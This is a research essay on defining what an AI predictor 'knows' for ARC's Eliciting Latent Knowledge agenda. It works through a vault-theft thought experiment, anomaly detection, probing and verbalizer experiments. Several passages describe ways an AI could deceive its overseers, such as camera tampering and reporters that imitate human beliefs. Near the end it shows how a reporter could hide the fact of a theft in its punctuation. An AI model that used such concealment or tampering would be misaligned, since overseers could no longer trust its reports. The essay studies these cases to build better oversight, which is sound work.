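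Abstaining makes a similar trick possible. A program can recognize one particular night, give the right answer for it and abstain on every other night. It never makes a mistake, so it qualifies. Demski noted that the trick requires extra information, and that the amount depends on how hard the situation is to recognize. The amount can be small. If there are only a million possible nights, singling out one of them takes about 20 bits, no more than it took to point to *n*. (Real camera footage varies far more, so the trick would take more bits.) The trick is essentially the rule "on every night except this one" that would have kept ARC's alarm ringing. One could require the program to answer in a reasonable share of situations, but somebody would have to choose that share.

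The definition is also too strict, because the program must be right every time it does not abstain. A program that gets X right 95% of the time does not qualify. Suppose the door log occasionally misses a break-in and nothing in the trace shows when. No program can then qualify by reading *n*, although most people would say that a guard can know of a theft from an equally reliable alarm.

A predictor could use such an imperfect note to improve its forecasts, so L-knowledge can exclude facts that count as knowledge on the use view. Demski acknowledged that knowledge might not always imply L-knowledge. He conjectured, but did not prove, that a system whose plans importantly rely on X has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low *L*.

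### Knowledge by degrees

Demski mentioned a relaxed version that would require the program to be right only some percentage of the time. In the vault example, a fixed percentage would have to be above 90%, because a program that always answers "no theft" is right 90% of the time. A better measure is how much the data improve an observer's guess over the best guess it could make without them.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of this kind. They start with a set *V* of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The observer assigns probabilities to the possible values of some fact *Y* and pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest average penalty it can achieve without any data, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *D*) the lowest it can achieve with data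 *D*. The usable information in *D* about *Y* is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*D* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *D*)

Without data, an observer of the vault does best by giving theft a probability of 10% every night, for an average penalty of 0.47 bits. An observer that can read *n* incurs no penalty, so *n* is worth 0.47 bits. If a fault flipped *n* at random on 5% of nights, *n* would still be worth 0.30 bits, so imperfect knowledge has some value on this measure. The program that always answers "no theft" gains nothing over guessing.

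Usable information is an average over many nights, but overseers want to know about tonight. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when the observer would have done better without the data. This single-case value is about −1.5 bits on a night when the faulty note is 1 but there is no theft.

Xu and colleagues use an example much like Demski's books. With unlimited computing power, anyone could turn an encrypted text into the plain text or the reverse, so under Claude Shannon's information theory both contain the same information about anything one might want to predict. But a person or an ordinary learning algorithm can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text. Decryption creates usable information, even though no amount of processing can add information in Shannon's sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats a similar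 conflict as a paradox, since mathematicians can derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information.

This answers the question the domino argument left open, whether a stored result differs from one that nobody has computed. To an observer that can read only a single number from the trace, the door log may provide no usable information, while *n* provides 0.47 bits. The predictor created those bits when it computed *n*. But this answer depends on *V*, just as L-knowledge depends on *L*. If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information becomes Shannon information again, and the inference standard applies again.

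### Dictionaries and tracks in the snow

Many things carry easily used information without knowing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model knowing about the world from people learning about the world by interacting with the model. A person can learn from a dictionary, but the dictionary probably does not know anything. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow does not know about the animals. An overseer who reads *n* with a probe may likewise be learning about the theft from a predictor that does not know of it.

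Limiting the effort allowed for extracting information excludes some of these cases. One of Flint's counterexamples to an earlier definition was a rock orbiting the Earth, which picks up information about human affairs because light reflected from the Earth slightly changes its surface. Extracting that information would take an absurd amount of work. The snow is a less clear case, since a program that interprets tracks must include a description of each animal's feet. People design dictionaries to be easy to consult, so no sensible limit on effort would exclude them.

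A better reply makes knowledge relative to an agent. A commenter on Flint's post proposed that a region R contains knowledge about X, accessible to an agent A, to the extent that A can make its behavior depend on X by observing R rather than X itself. The words in the dictionary are then accessible to a reader, and the sunken map would be accessible to a helmsman if someone moved it onto his ship. Ten thousand hours of film of the coast would be less accessible than a map, because the helmsman would have to watch it before steering by it. In Demski's example, too, the owner knows how to write SuperSort, not the book.

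Logicians had a similar idea earlier. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review several ways to avoid this result. One is algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced in 1994. The agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to a statement, and it knows the statement only if the answer is "Yes". The "?" allows the algorithm to abstain, as Demski's first bit does. But the algorithm has to be the agent's own, whereas L-knowledge requires only that some suitable program exists. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* uses "explicit knowledge" for what an agent can compute this way and "implicit knowledge" for everything that follows from its information.

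So it matters which agent has access to *n*. If only the overseer with the probe has access, the comparison with snow tracks stands. The availability view needs the predictor to have access. Unlike snow, the predictor has outputs that could depend on the information, and a single new connection from *n* to the forecast would be enough. But its forecasts are already perfect, so the connection could only make them worse. The reader who proposed the agent-relative definition ran into the same difficulty. A helmsman on the far side of the world has no reason to consult a map of this coast, and making him use it would require changing his goals, which is not a small change.

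John Wentworth, another commenter, described a model of information that avoids this difficulty, in which an agent that cannot tell two states of the world apart must take the same action in both. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron must treat them alike, but if he has a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently, even if the best treatment is the same for both. In the same way, *n* allows the predictor to behave differently on theft nights, whether or not it would gain anything from this. The model leaves out the effort of interpreting the symbols, so it still needs a limit like Demski's.

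The best form of the availability view seems to be that the predictor knows a fact if it could easily make its outputs depend on that fact, whatever its goals are. This excludes dictionaries and snow, which have no outputs to change. Some people will still feel that a potential connection between a fact and the predictor's outputs is not enough for knowledge.

Hofweber and colleagues have another argument that this reply does not answer. They hold that the standard of correctness for a belief is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. A language model trained only to predict text has internal states whose function is to help predict text, and a false state that does this well is not defective. If the argument carries over to the vault, *n* is not a belief, because it has no function. But the record *r* isn't a belief either, because its function is to help forecast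 pictures. The argument therefore also counts against the use view, at least until further training rewards the predictor for being truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think such training can turn these states into beliefs.

### Choosing a limit

The theft note does not require a precise value for the limit *L*. Reading *n* might take a program that scores about 50 on Demski's scale, and interpreting the door log might take one that scores several hundred. For any *L* between those scores, the predictor knows of the theft while it computes *n* and stops knowing when the engineer deletes that step.

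But suppose the SuperSort book is encrypted with a 128-bit key. No computer could find the key by trying all the possibilities, but a program that already contains the key needs only 128 extra bits plus the decryption procedure. The rules for interpreting a door log could be longer than that. An *L* high enough to cover ordinary interpretation may therefore also cover the encrypted book, which the definition was supposed to exclude.

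But *K* + log *T* measures roughly how long a blind search through all programs would take to find the right one and run it. Engineers and learning algorithms can find rules for reading a door log far faster than a blind search could, but nobody knows how to do that for a random key. Demski pointed out that a program may be easy to run but intractable to find. A better definition would measure how hard it is to find the program by methods people have, but a predictor's knowledge would then depend on the state of people's technology.

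Demski had a practical reason to prefer a generous limit. He was concerned about systems that ignore important information as well as systems that exploit it, and extra answers from a reporter are harmless, as in the domino case. This is a good reason to build a reporter that covers as much as its overseers' resources allow, but it does not show that everything the reporter covers is knowledge.

*L* could instead be proportional to the predictor's size, but then a predictor could "know" more just because it was made less efficient. No limit of this kind settles how to treat a predictor that has stored the times when the vault door opened and the last guard left, but has never compared them. A program could compare them in a few steps, so the predictor counts as knowing that the building was empty when the door opened, unless *L* is so low that it barely covers reading a stored number.

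## Explaining more of what the model already does

The theft is not needed to explain the copying predictor's forecasts because none of them depends on the note *n*. But a real model usually has many outputs and receives many kinds of input, and an investigator examines only some of them. One way to repair the explanation-based definition is to explain more of the model's outputs, across more kinds of input, without changing the test or the model. If a note seems unused in one group of forecasts, the investigator checks whether the same weights use it in another.

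### A forecast of the weight

In the version of the predictor that uses *n* to forecast the pressure plate's reading, suppose the diamond weighs 100 grams and the fake weighs 95. The forecast in grams is:

plate forecast = 100 − 5*n*

With thefts in 10% of episodes, the average forecast is 99.5 grams. The forecast is 4.5 grams below that on theft nights and 0.5 grams above it on other nights, so its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 0.1 × 4.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 2.25.

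To see how much of this variance *n* explains, the investigator fixes *n* at its average value of 0.1 in every episode and changes nothing else. Christiano used the same operation in his reply to Varma under the Alignment Research Center's post. The plate forecast becomes 99.5 grams every night, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 2.25, which equals the original variance. So *n* explains all the variation in this output, and the theft belongs in the explanation.

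The Alignment Research Center proposed an experiment with a similar mix of outputs. In a small grid world, a robot can push a diamond and some rocks of various colors and weights. The diamond starts on a pressure plate, and two cameras record the color of whatever is in front of them. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The model has to predict the readings from both cameras and the plate at every step. The center expected that the model would need additional prediction targets, such as the full state of the world, to learn how that world works.

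The center imagined those extra targets in a form that people cannot understand. Anyone who reads a plate forecast of 95 grams can see that something is wrong without a reporter. Adding outputs to the explained set is most useful when the overseers cannot understand those outputs. The theft can then be part of the explanation of what the model does, but the overseers still need a reporter to find out about it.

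### Nights when nobody asks

Another version of the predictor uses *n* only on certain inputs. The vault has a small screen that is blank on most nights. On 2% of nights, chosen without regard to thefts, an appraiser who is never wrong examines the stone after any thief has left, and the screen shows 1 if the stone is genuine and 0 if it is fake. The predictor's input shows whether an appraisal is due, and if so the predictor forecasts the verdict as 1 − *n*.

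An explained set without the appraisals also leaves out the theft. If the set includes the appraisals, *n* explains all of the variation in the verdicts. But 98% of thefts happen on nights without an appraisal, when the screen stays blank whatever *n* is. Does the predictor know about a theft on one of those nights?

On a theft night without an appraisal, the model shows one of the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list but not another. The note's correlation with thefts lowers the loss in general, because it makes the forecasts of verdicts correct. But the sign that concerns the particular input is missing, because the same picture and blank screen would have been just as accurate without a theft.

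The Alignment Research Center's alarm, which also works one input at a time, would not go off on such a night. The copying rule explains the picture and the lack of an appraisal explains the blank screen, so the theft isn't needed to explain either.

Knowledge does not seem to require *n* to affect the output on the night in question. If it did, the predictor would know of only one theft in fifty, even though it works out *n* from the door log in the same way every night. Similarly, people who know the capital of France still know it when they are talking about something else.

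However, looking only at the whole distribution credits the model with too much knowledge. Another predictor might read the door log only when an appraisal is due. The theft would still help explain its outputs overall, but on most theft nights it would have no internal record of the theft. A reasonable compromise is to require both that a variable help explain the outputs somewhere in the explained set and that the model has computed it correctly on the night in question. By that standard, the predictor that always computes *n* knows of every theft, while the one that reads the log only for appraisals knows of one in fifty.

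A similar question arises for language models. In one of ARC's suggested test cases, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may expect the character to be ignorant or to lie. An investigator could enlarge the explained set with stories in which a well-informed character faces the same question. If the model answers correctly in those stories, it has the answer in some form, but the compromise still requires evidence that it worked out the answer while writing the first story. It may well have done so if it expected the character to lie, since it had to avoid the truth, but it may never have done so if it expected the character to be ignorant.

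### Tomorrow's forecast

The predictor may use *n* tomorrow even if nothing reads it tonight. Suppose the predictor saves *n* overnight, and a cleaner wipes the stone every morning with the lights on. Wiping leaves a diamond bright but makes the fake dull. The predictor forecasts a dull stone if last night's *n* was 1 and a bright one otherwise.

The theft plays no part in the explanation if the explained set ends at midnight. If the set runs until noon, the theft explains why one in ten morning forecasts shows a dull stone. If dull counts as 1 and bright as 0, the variance of this forecast is 0.09, and fixing *n* at its average raises the squared error from 0 to 0.09. The investigator can find this out before morning, because the weights already determine what the predictor will do with the note.

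By the standard for the appraiser's nights, what a predictor knows tonight does not depend on whether it makes a forecast tomorrow. If its operators switch it off at midnight after a theft, it never makes the morning forecast, but it still knows what *n* represents, because *n* has the right value tonight and the same weights use it on other mornings.

This also helps with Flint's ship, which sank with an accurate map on board that nobody had used. If crews normally steer home by the maps they draw, then an explanation of how such ships get home includes the maps, and the lost ship's crew can count as having known the coast. Flint does not say whether other ships used their maps. If a ship's crew always draws maps but never consults them, the larger set makes no difference.

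### One output in a thousand

Enlarging the explained set creates a new problem, because a note can be essential to one output and still account for almost none of the total variance. Suppose the plate forecast is one of 1,000 outputs, and the other 999 do not depend on *n*. If the investigator rescales each output to a variance of 1 and counts them all equally, the total variance is 1,000 and the note accounts for only 0.1% of it.

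A complete explanation would still include the theft. But explanations of large models will probably be approximate, and one that covers 99.9% of the behavior looks very good. The procedure behind the Alignment Research Center's alarm accepts any sub-explanation (a subset of the mechanisms in the full explanation) that covers at least 1 − ε of the behavior in training.

If ε is 1%, a sub-explanation has to cover at least 990 of the 1,000 units. One that leaves out the note covers 999, so the note may be dropped. The note is guaranteed to stay only if ε is below 0.1%.

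Even when there are few outputs, a note can account for little of the variation if it matters only on rare inputs. In the version with the appraiser, the picture forecast has a variance of 0.25, counting a diamond as 1 and a black frame as 0. Verdicts have a variance of 0.09 but appear on only 2% of nights, so they add 0.0018 to the total. The note accounts for about 0.7% of the variation, which is below an ε of 1%, so it may be dropped here too.

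This result does not show that these predictors are unaware of the theft, because ε was designed for the alarm, which works only if thefts can be left out of the list of normal reasons. If the plate forecast is the only output, every sub-explanation that covers 99% of the variance must include *n*. The procedure then treats *n* as part of the normal explanation, and the alarm does not go off when the forecast falls to 95 grams. For a definition of knowledge, however, a fact that every good explanation must include is the clearest case of something the model knows, so a value of ε that suits the alarm may be wrong for defining knowledge.

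Pooling doesn't help the alarm much either. On a theft night, the plate forecast is 4.5 grams, or three standard deviations, below its average, which adds 9 units of squared deviation. If the other outputs vary by their usual amount, they add about 999. A sub-explanation without the note still covers 999 of the 1,008 units, or 99.1%, and the remaining 9 would be easy to overlook.

ARC gives a more extreme example, in which ε is one in a billion and the model's behavior depends on a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion ways of working out that objects stay where they are. The procedure can ignore any one of them. If the diamond stays on camera because of one of these harmless factors, the procedure cannot tell that factor from tampering and may raise a false alarm. ARC considered this a mild problem and suggested using a smaller ε or asking the AI for plans that rely on the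 usual mix of reasons. But ε must still exceed the share of bad reasons, so a smaller ε needs cleaner data.

The example is a bigger problem if we use the same threshold to define knowledge. Each of the billion factors would be dispensable, so the model could rely on a billion facts without counting as knowing any of them.

### Every output by itself

The obvious remedy is to test each output separately and require a good explanation to account for nearly all of the variation in every one. The note explains all of the variation in the plate forecast, and the 999 other outputs no longer make a difference.

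But now the size of the effect does not matter. If the fake were a millionth of a gram too light and the predictor forecast 100 − 0.000001*n* grams, *n* would still explain all of the variation in that output. It would also explain all of the variation in a status line that printed *n*, even if nobody ever read it. If two predictors were identical except for this line, only the one with the line would count as knowing of the theft.

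If any effect on any output is enough, the definition could count almost everything a large language model stores as knowledge. The model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, and most values inside it probably shift at least one of these probabilities slightly. If the explained set also includes every possible input, however bizarre, even more values will affect some output.

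One could require the effect to lower the loss, as the list of signs in the ELK report does. This would exclude accidental effects and a status line that plays no part in training, but not the forecast that is off by a millionth of a gram, which lowers the loss very slightly. To exclude that forecast, someone would have to choose a minimum size for the effect.

It might be better to be selective about facts instead of outputs. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to answer questions that already mean something to people, and they count a failure against a proposal only if the model hid something that matters. A theft matters even if the only output that depends on it is trivial. With this approach, the separate test adds little to a reporter's job that its overseers would not want anyway, which is a good reason to use the test when designing a reporter. It is still hard to believe that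 whether a model knows a fact depends on an unread status line.

### Deciding what is worth explaining

Weighting the outputs by importance would avoid both extremes, but somebody has to supply the weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 critique by a former ARC researcher, describes the same difficulty in the search for explanations. ARC hoped to train an explanation alongside the model, with a loss function that reflected how important each thing was to explain. The search would have limited compute, and could miss signs of deception if it used too much of that compute on unimportant regularities. The critique calls dividing up the compute "capacity allocation" and argues that nobody knew how to do it.

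One of its examples also shows a danger in trying to explain more of what the model does. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, deriving both facts from gravity would be a better explanation than listing them separately. A search that rewarded such connections might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never had.

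The critique's concern is the wasted computation. A definition of knowledge faces a different problem, which is that the best explanation of a large set of behaviors could include a fact the model does not know. The larger the set, the more there is to gain from a unifying theory. Requiring explanations to refer only to what the model knows, a kind of restriction the critique considers, would make the definition circular. A safer restriction is to mention only variables that the model computes and that affect the outputs in question, which rules out gravity here without using the word "know".

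ARC also considered working backward from disasters. In this plan, a slow but reliable detector assesses whether a proposed action would be catastrophic, and the behavior to explain is that the detector rarely flags an action. This would focus the explanation on outcomes people fear and remove the need to rank thousands of outputs. But according to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's result back to the relevant parts of the model. The detector might also recognize a theft by its own means, in which case explaining its result would not show that the model knew about the theft.

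### Two sensors that should agree

ARC's two-sensor proposal offers a more principled way to choose what to explain. The developers pick two outputs that should agree because both depend on the fact they care about, and then require the model's explanation to account for the agreement. In the vault example, the two outputs are the picture of an undisturbed diamond and the reading of an undisturbed plate.

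The Alignment Research Center introduced this idea to deal with false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the usual reason for a good picture is that no thief came. If the AI later stops a thief in a new way, the diamond is safe, but the alarm may sound because the reason for the good picture is new. To accept new ways of protecting the diamond while still rejecting new ways of faking the readings, the center proposed looking for the latest common cause of the camera's and the plate's readings. After a successful defense, as on a quiet night, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both the camera and the plate, their readings no longer depend on the diamond.

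Suppose both sensors look normal in 90% of training episodes. The diamond is really there in 89.9% of all episodes, and a robber has fooled both sensors in 0.1%. With ε at 1%, an explanation may leave out the robber as a source of agreement, because the diamond accounts for 99.9% of it. On a new input, the explanation must also account for the camera and the plate separately. The procedure looks for the permitted explanation that accounts for the least of their agreement on that input.

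If a robber has fooled both sensors, one can explain the good picture by the tampering with the camera and the good plate reading by the tampering with the plate, while leaving out that a single robber did both. The agreement between the sensors then has no explanation, so the alarm sounds. If a clever defense has saved the diamond, explaining either reading requires the step from the defense to a safe diamond. The explanation of the training data already includes the step from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. These two steps together explain the agreement, so the alarm stays silent.

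The same idea keeps the definition from counting every trivial output, such as a single unread status line. Suppose the fake is too light and also fails to glint, and that *n* controls both forecasts. On lit nights, counting a glint as 1, the covariance between the glint and the plate reading (a measure of how much they vary together) is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Fixing *n* at its average reduces the covariance to zero. So *n* explains all of the agreement between two sensors that the developers chose because both should respond to a theft.

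The choice of sensors still matters a lot. In the version where *n* affects only the plate, the picture depends on the light and the plate depends on the theft, and the light and the theft are independent. The predictor forecasts a diamond together with 100 grams in 45% of episodes, the product of 50% and 90%, as independence implies. Because the picture and the plate don't covary, a test based only on agreement misses the note, even though the note explains everything about the plate.

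ARC set the proposal aside until it had a clearer account of explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a later post by the same former researcher, describes another use of several sensors. Deleting half of the actions in a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. Deleting half of the actions in a plan that really protects the diamond may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. ARC hoped to use the fragility of tampering plans to detect them.

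The post gives a counterexample that ARC acknowledged but had not solved. If a robber attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them all, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, and the cameras may then disagree. There is also no established way to run the test on explanations instead of actions. The test would not help with the copying predictor either, because deleting entries from the door log can change *n* but not the picture.

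### The note that still has no reader

The original copying predictor's only output is the picture. It has no plate to forecast, no appraiser and no morning after. The note explains none of the variation in the picture, whatever weight the picture receives and however small ε is. An investigator can correct a mistaken verdict about the other versions by examining more of what they do, but can't do so for this one because it does nothing else.

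The only way to include *n* without changing the model is to count the model's internal computations as behavior too. ARC's plans have moved in roughly this direction, though for other reasons. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC no longer thought it needed capacity allocation. It wanted a single explanation of the whole network instead of choosing behaviors to explain. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters. It would help answer typical questions about the network, though a very specific question might need extra information.

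A successful explanation of this kind should help to answer how often *n* equals 1, since that is a question about the network. It should also help with any other structured quantity that the network computes, even if no output depends on it. If appearing in such an explanation were enough for knowledge, the definition would no longer distinguish information that a model uses from information that it only stores. ARC proposed such explanations as a goal for explaining networks and did not offer them in the reply as a definition of knowledge. Anyone who wants to keep behavior in the definition and still say that the copying predictor knows of the theft has to count behavior that the predictor would show only after some change to it.

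## Explaining what the model would do if questioned or retrained

The second way to repair the explanation-based definition is to add to the explained set what a model would do if someone asked it a new question, attached a reporter to it, or lightly fine-tuned it, meaning trained it briefly on a few more examples. We judge people's knowledge similarly. A man may not mention the street he grew up on for years, but we still say he knows its name because he would tell us if we asked.

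The copying predictor only outputs pictures, so nobody can ask it a question. But an engineer can attach a reader, a program that takes the predictor's internal state as input. Suppose the reader outputs the value of the note *n*, which is 1 or 0. As with the forecast of a dull stone, the note explains all of the variance in the reader's output, which is 0.09, so the theft now belongs in the explanation and the predictor counts as knowing about it.

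This seems to suit ELK well, because overseers plan to attach a reporter anyway. But the new behavior comes partly from the reader, so somebody has to decide which readers to allow.

### How the definition collapses

Let *h* be the predictor's internal state on a given night, and let *R* be the set of permitted readers. A reader *r* turns the state into an output, *r*(*h*). Under the repaired definition, the predictor knows X if some reader in *R* produces a behavior that X helps to explain. Now take any fact X that a reader in *R* can decode:

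1. For this reader, *r*(*h*) is 1 whenever X is true and 0 whenever it is false.
2. Attaching the reader to the predictor creates a system with *r*(*h*) as one of its outputs.
3. X explains all of the variation in that output, because the two always match.
4. The predictor therefore knows X.

The argument works for any X, whether or not the predictor ever uses it. So the predictor knows everything that *R* can decode from *h*. The explanatory condition no longer rules out any X that *R* can decode, because anyone with a reader for X can use it to produce a behavior that X explains.

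If *R* contains every possible function, the predictor knows everything that *h* determines. This is the inference standard, which the domino argument refuted. If *R* contains only linear readers, which output a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, knowledge is just linear decodability.

Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information depends in the same way on which readers are permitted. If the readers are linear and guess a value with a fixed bell-shaped spread around it, usable information equals the variance of the fact multiplied by the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. For the theft and *n*, this is 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which is also the variance of the reader's output.

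Research on language models ran into a close relative of this collapse. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked how much BERT, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, knows about grammar. They assumed that BERT never gives exactly the same numbers to two words in different contexts. An unrestricted reader can then recover the whole sentence from the numbers. Let *S* be the sentence, *T* a grammatical property, and *I* the Shannon information that one carries about the other. Processing can't add Shannon information, so

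*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; *S*)

BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it never gives two different inputs the same internal state. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Trained networks keep a lot of their input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct a text from the activations (internal numbers) of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and it did so with high fidelity when given the activations for every word at one layer. They then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses.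 On four of the six, it scored at least as high as a copy trained to answer questions from the activations directly. A powerful enough model that reads activations can therefore recover the input and work out the answer itself, so its success doesn't show that the model that produced the activations had worked anything out.

### Which readers to permit

The definition needs a limit on *R*. One option is to count only outputs that developers trained the model to produce. This includes the plate forecast and the appraiser's verdict in the versions of the predictor that have them, but not an output that somebody adds later to read *n*. The copying predictor then counts as ignorant again, so the second repair achieves no more than the first.

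This option also makes knowledge depend on training history, which mechanistic explanation was supposed to leave out. Suppose two predictors have identical weights and each has an output that copies *n*. One engineer trained that output in the first predictor on records of past thefts, and another set the output's weights by hand in the second. Under this option, only the first predictor would know of the theft.

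A rule that allows only questions to the unmodified model is closer to how we treat people. Under this rule, the copying predictor would not know of the theft, since its forecast ignores *n* whatever the input. But a language model would count as knowing any fact that it would give in answer to some question.

The model may have worked out some of those answers only when asked. Many people can work out that 17 × 23 is 391, but few knew it before they did the multiplication. A model that has stored the time a door opened and the time the last guard left may compare them only when a question requires it. The question can also supply information the model lacked, such as the key to a cipher in a long prompt. Excluding such prompts requires a limit on how much help a question may give.

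The rule also leaves out the case that ELK is mainly about. A model may represent a fact, such as the theft, and still answer every question with what a human would believe after watching the footage. The theft then explains none of the model's answers, so under the rule the model counts as ignorant because it does not answer honestly.

Another option is to limit the complexity of the change, measured as in L-knowledge by the length of the reader in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Suppose the internal state has 4,096 (2¹²) numbers, so pointing to *n* takes 12 bits, and an instruction to copy it takes 3 more. A second predictor encrypts its note with a 128-bit key and mixes in a new random number each night. Without the random number, there would be only two encrypted notes, and a reader could learn which one meant "theft" without the key. A third predictor does the same but also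 keeps the key in its internal state. The values below are only illustrative.

| How the predictor stores the note | Finding the note or supplying the key | Instructions | Log of running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Encrypted, key not stored | 128 | 40 | 20 | 188 |
| Encrypted, key stored | 12 | 40 | 20 | 72 |

With a limit of 100, the predictor with the plain note knows of the theft, and the one with the encrypted note and no key does not. The predictor that stores its key also knows, because the reader only has to point to the key, not contain it. That seems right, since this predictor has everything it needs to decrypt the note.

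But only the limit separates these predictors. With the right reader attached, each has an output that the theft explains completely. We would get the same three results without mentioning explanation if we said that a model knows whatever a reader below the limit of 100 can decode. This is the availability view again, and it still needs a reason for choosing 100. A limit of 10 would exclude even the plain note, and a limit of 200 would admit all three.

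A stricter rule would permit only readers that pass on X without computing it. This allows the reader that copies *n*, but not one that interprets the door log or decrypts a note. It makes the explanatory condition a real constraint, because the predictor must already have worked out the fact that explains the reader's output.

However, it is hard to distinguish passing on a fact from computing it. Suppose a predictor stores how many people entered the vault tonight and how many left. A linear reader can subtract one number from the other and report how many are still inside, which the predictor never worked out. Banning arithmetic would exclude this reader, but also most readers for real networks, because a network often spreads one property across many numbers and a reader needs a weighted sum to recover it.

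It may be better to look for a step in the predictor after which X becomes much easier to read. In the copying predictor, a reader has to interpret the door log before the step that computes *n*, but afterwards it needs only 15 bits. This test has no sharp boundary either, since storing the two counts also makes it easier to find out how many people are inside. Still, it is the most promising of these restrictions, because it counts only the work the predictor has done. It also makes the added behavior unnecessary, because the test depends on the predictor having computed *n*, and the reader only lets people see the result.

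A verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, may supply facts of its own. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with made-up countries, foods and so on. Two kinds of verbalizer that had not seen the biographies got none of the answers right.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had learned about invented people and a target model that had not. The verbalizers answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. The target's activations could reveal a person's name, but not that person's favorite food, which the target had never learned. Lucky guesses may account for part of the score, because each kind of question had at most ten possible answers in this version. Even so, under a definition that counts a verbalizer's answers as the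 target's behavior, the target could be credited with facts that only the verbalizer has.

### Counting the reporter's own answers

Overseers want a definition of knowledge partly to tell when a reporter has failed. That judgment is circular if the explained set includes the reporter's own answers.

Suppose the reporter reads *n* and reports every theft. The theft explains its answers, so the predictor knows of the theft, and the reporter has told the truth about it. Now replace this reporter with one that imitates a human watching the footage. On every lit night it says that the diamond is safe, and the theft does not help explain its answers. If no other behavior depends on the theft, the predictor no longer knows of it, so this reporter has hidden nothing. Both reporters pass, although ELK is supposed to rule out the second kind.

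A reporter's answers can also depend on the predictor's state without being honest. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of entries to a contest for ELK proposals, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a human would consider possible after seeing the footage, and then describes that world as if it were real. Other entries rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, but the center replied that the reporter could hide information for that AI in its phrasing.

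The same trick would break the repaired definition. Suppose the imitating reporter always writes "The diamond is safe" but leaves off the final period on theft nights. The note *n* explains all the variation in punctuation, so under the definition the predictor knows of the theft and the reporter has failed. If an engineer corrects the punctuation, the predictor no longer knows and the reporter passes, even though its answers mean the same as before.

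Overseers could judge the reporter against the answers another reporter would have given. This definition fails as before if any possible reporter counts. Restricting it to honest reporters is circular, because overseers wanted the definition in order to recognize honest reporters. Resource limits and bans on computing X avoid this circularity because they don't refer to the reporter being examined. Overseers can first establish what the predictor has computed and then check the reporter's answers against it.

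### Whether training reveals the fact or teaches it

Fine-tuning the copying predictor to announce thefts requires showing it nights with the right answers attached, and those answers contain information about thefts. If the predictor then does well on new nights, the training may have revealed what *n* already recorded, or it may have taught the predictor to interpret the door log.

The type of training does not settle this. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good enough examples can give a model behaviors it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, may only make existing behaviors more common.

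Probes have the same problem, since researchers train them on correct answers too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicted them had to memorize them during its own training. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

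A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags.

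In the vault, a control task could give each pattern in the door log a random label, with "theft" for 10% of nights. A reader that sees only *n* scores 100% on the real task, but on the control it can do no better than the 90% it would get by always answering "no theft", so its selectivity is 10 points. A large reader with access to the whole state might memorize every pattern and score 100% on both tasks. Its selectivity would then be zero, even if it relied on *n* for the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline and treats low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what a probe has exploited.

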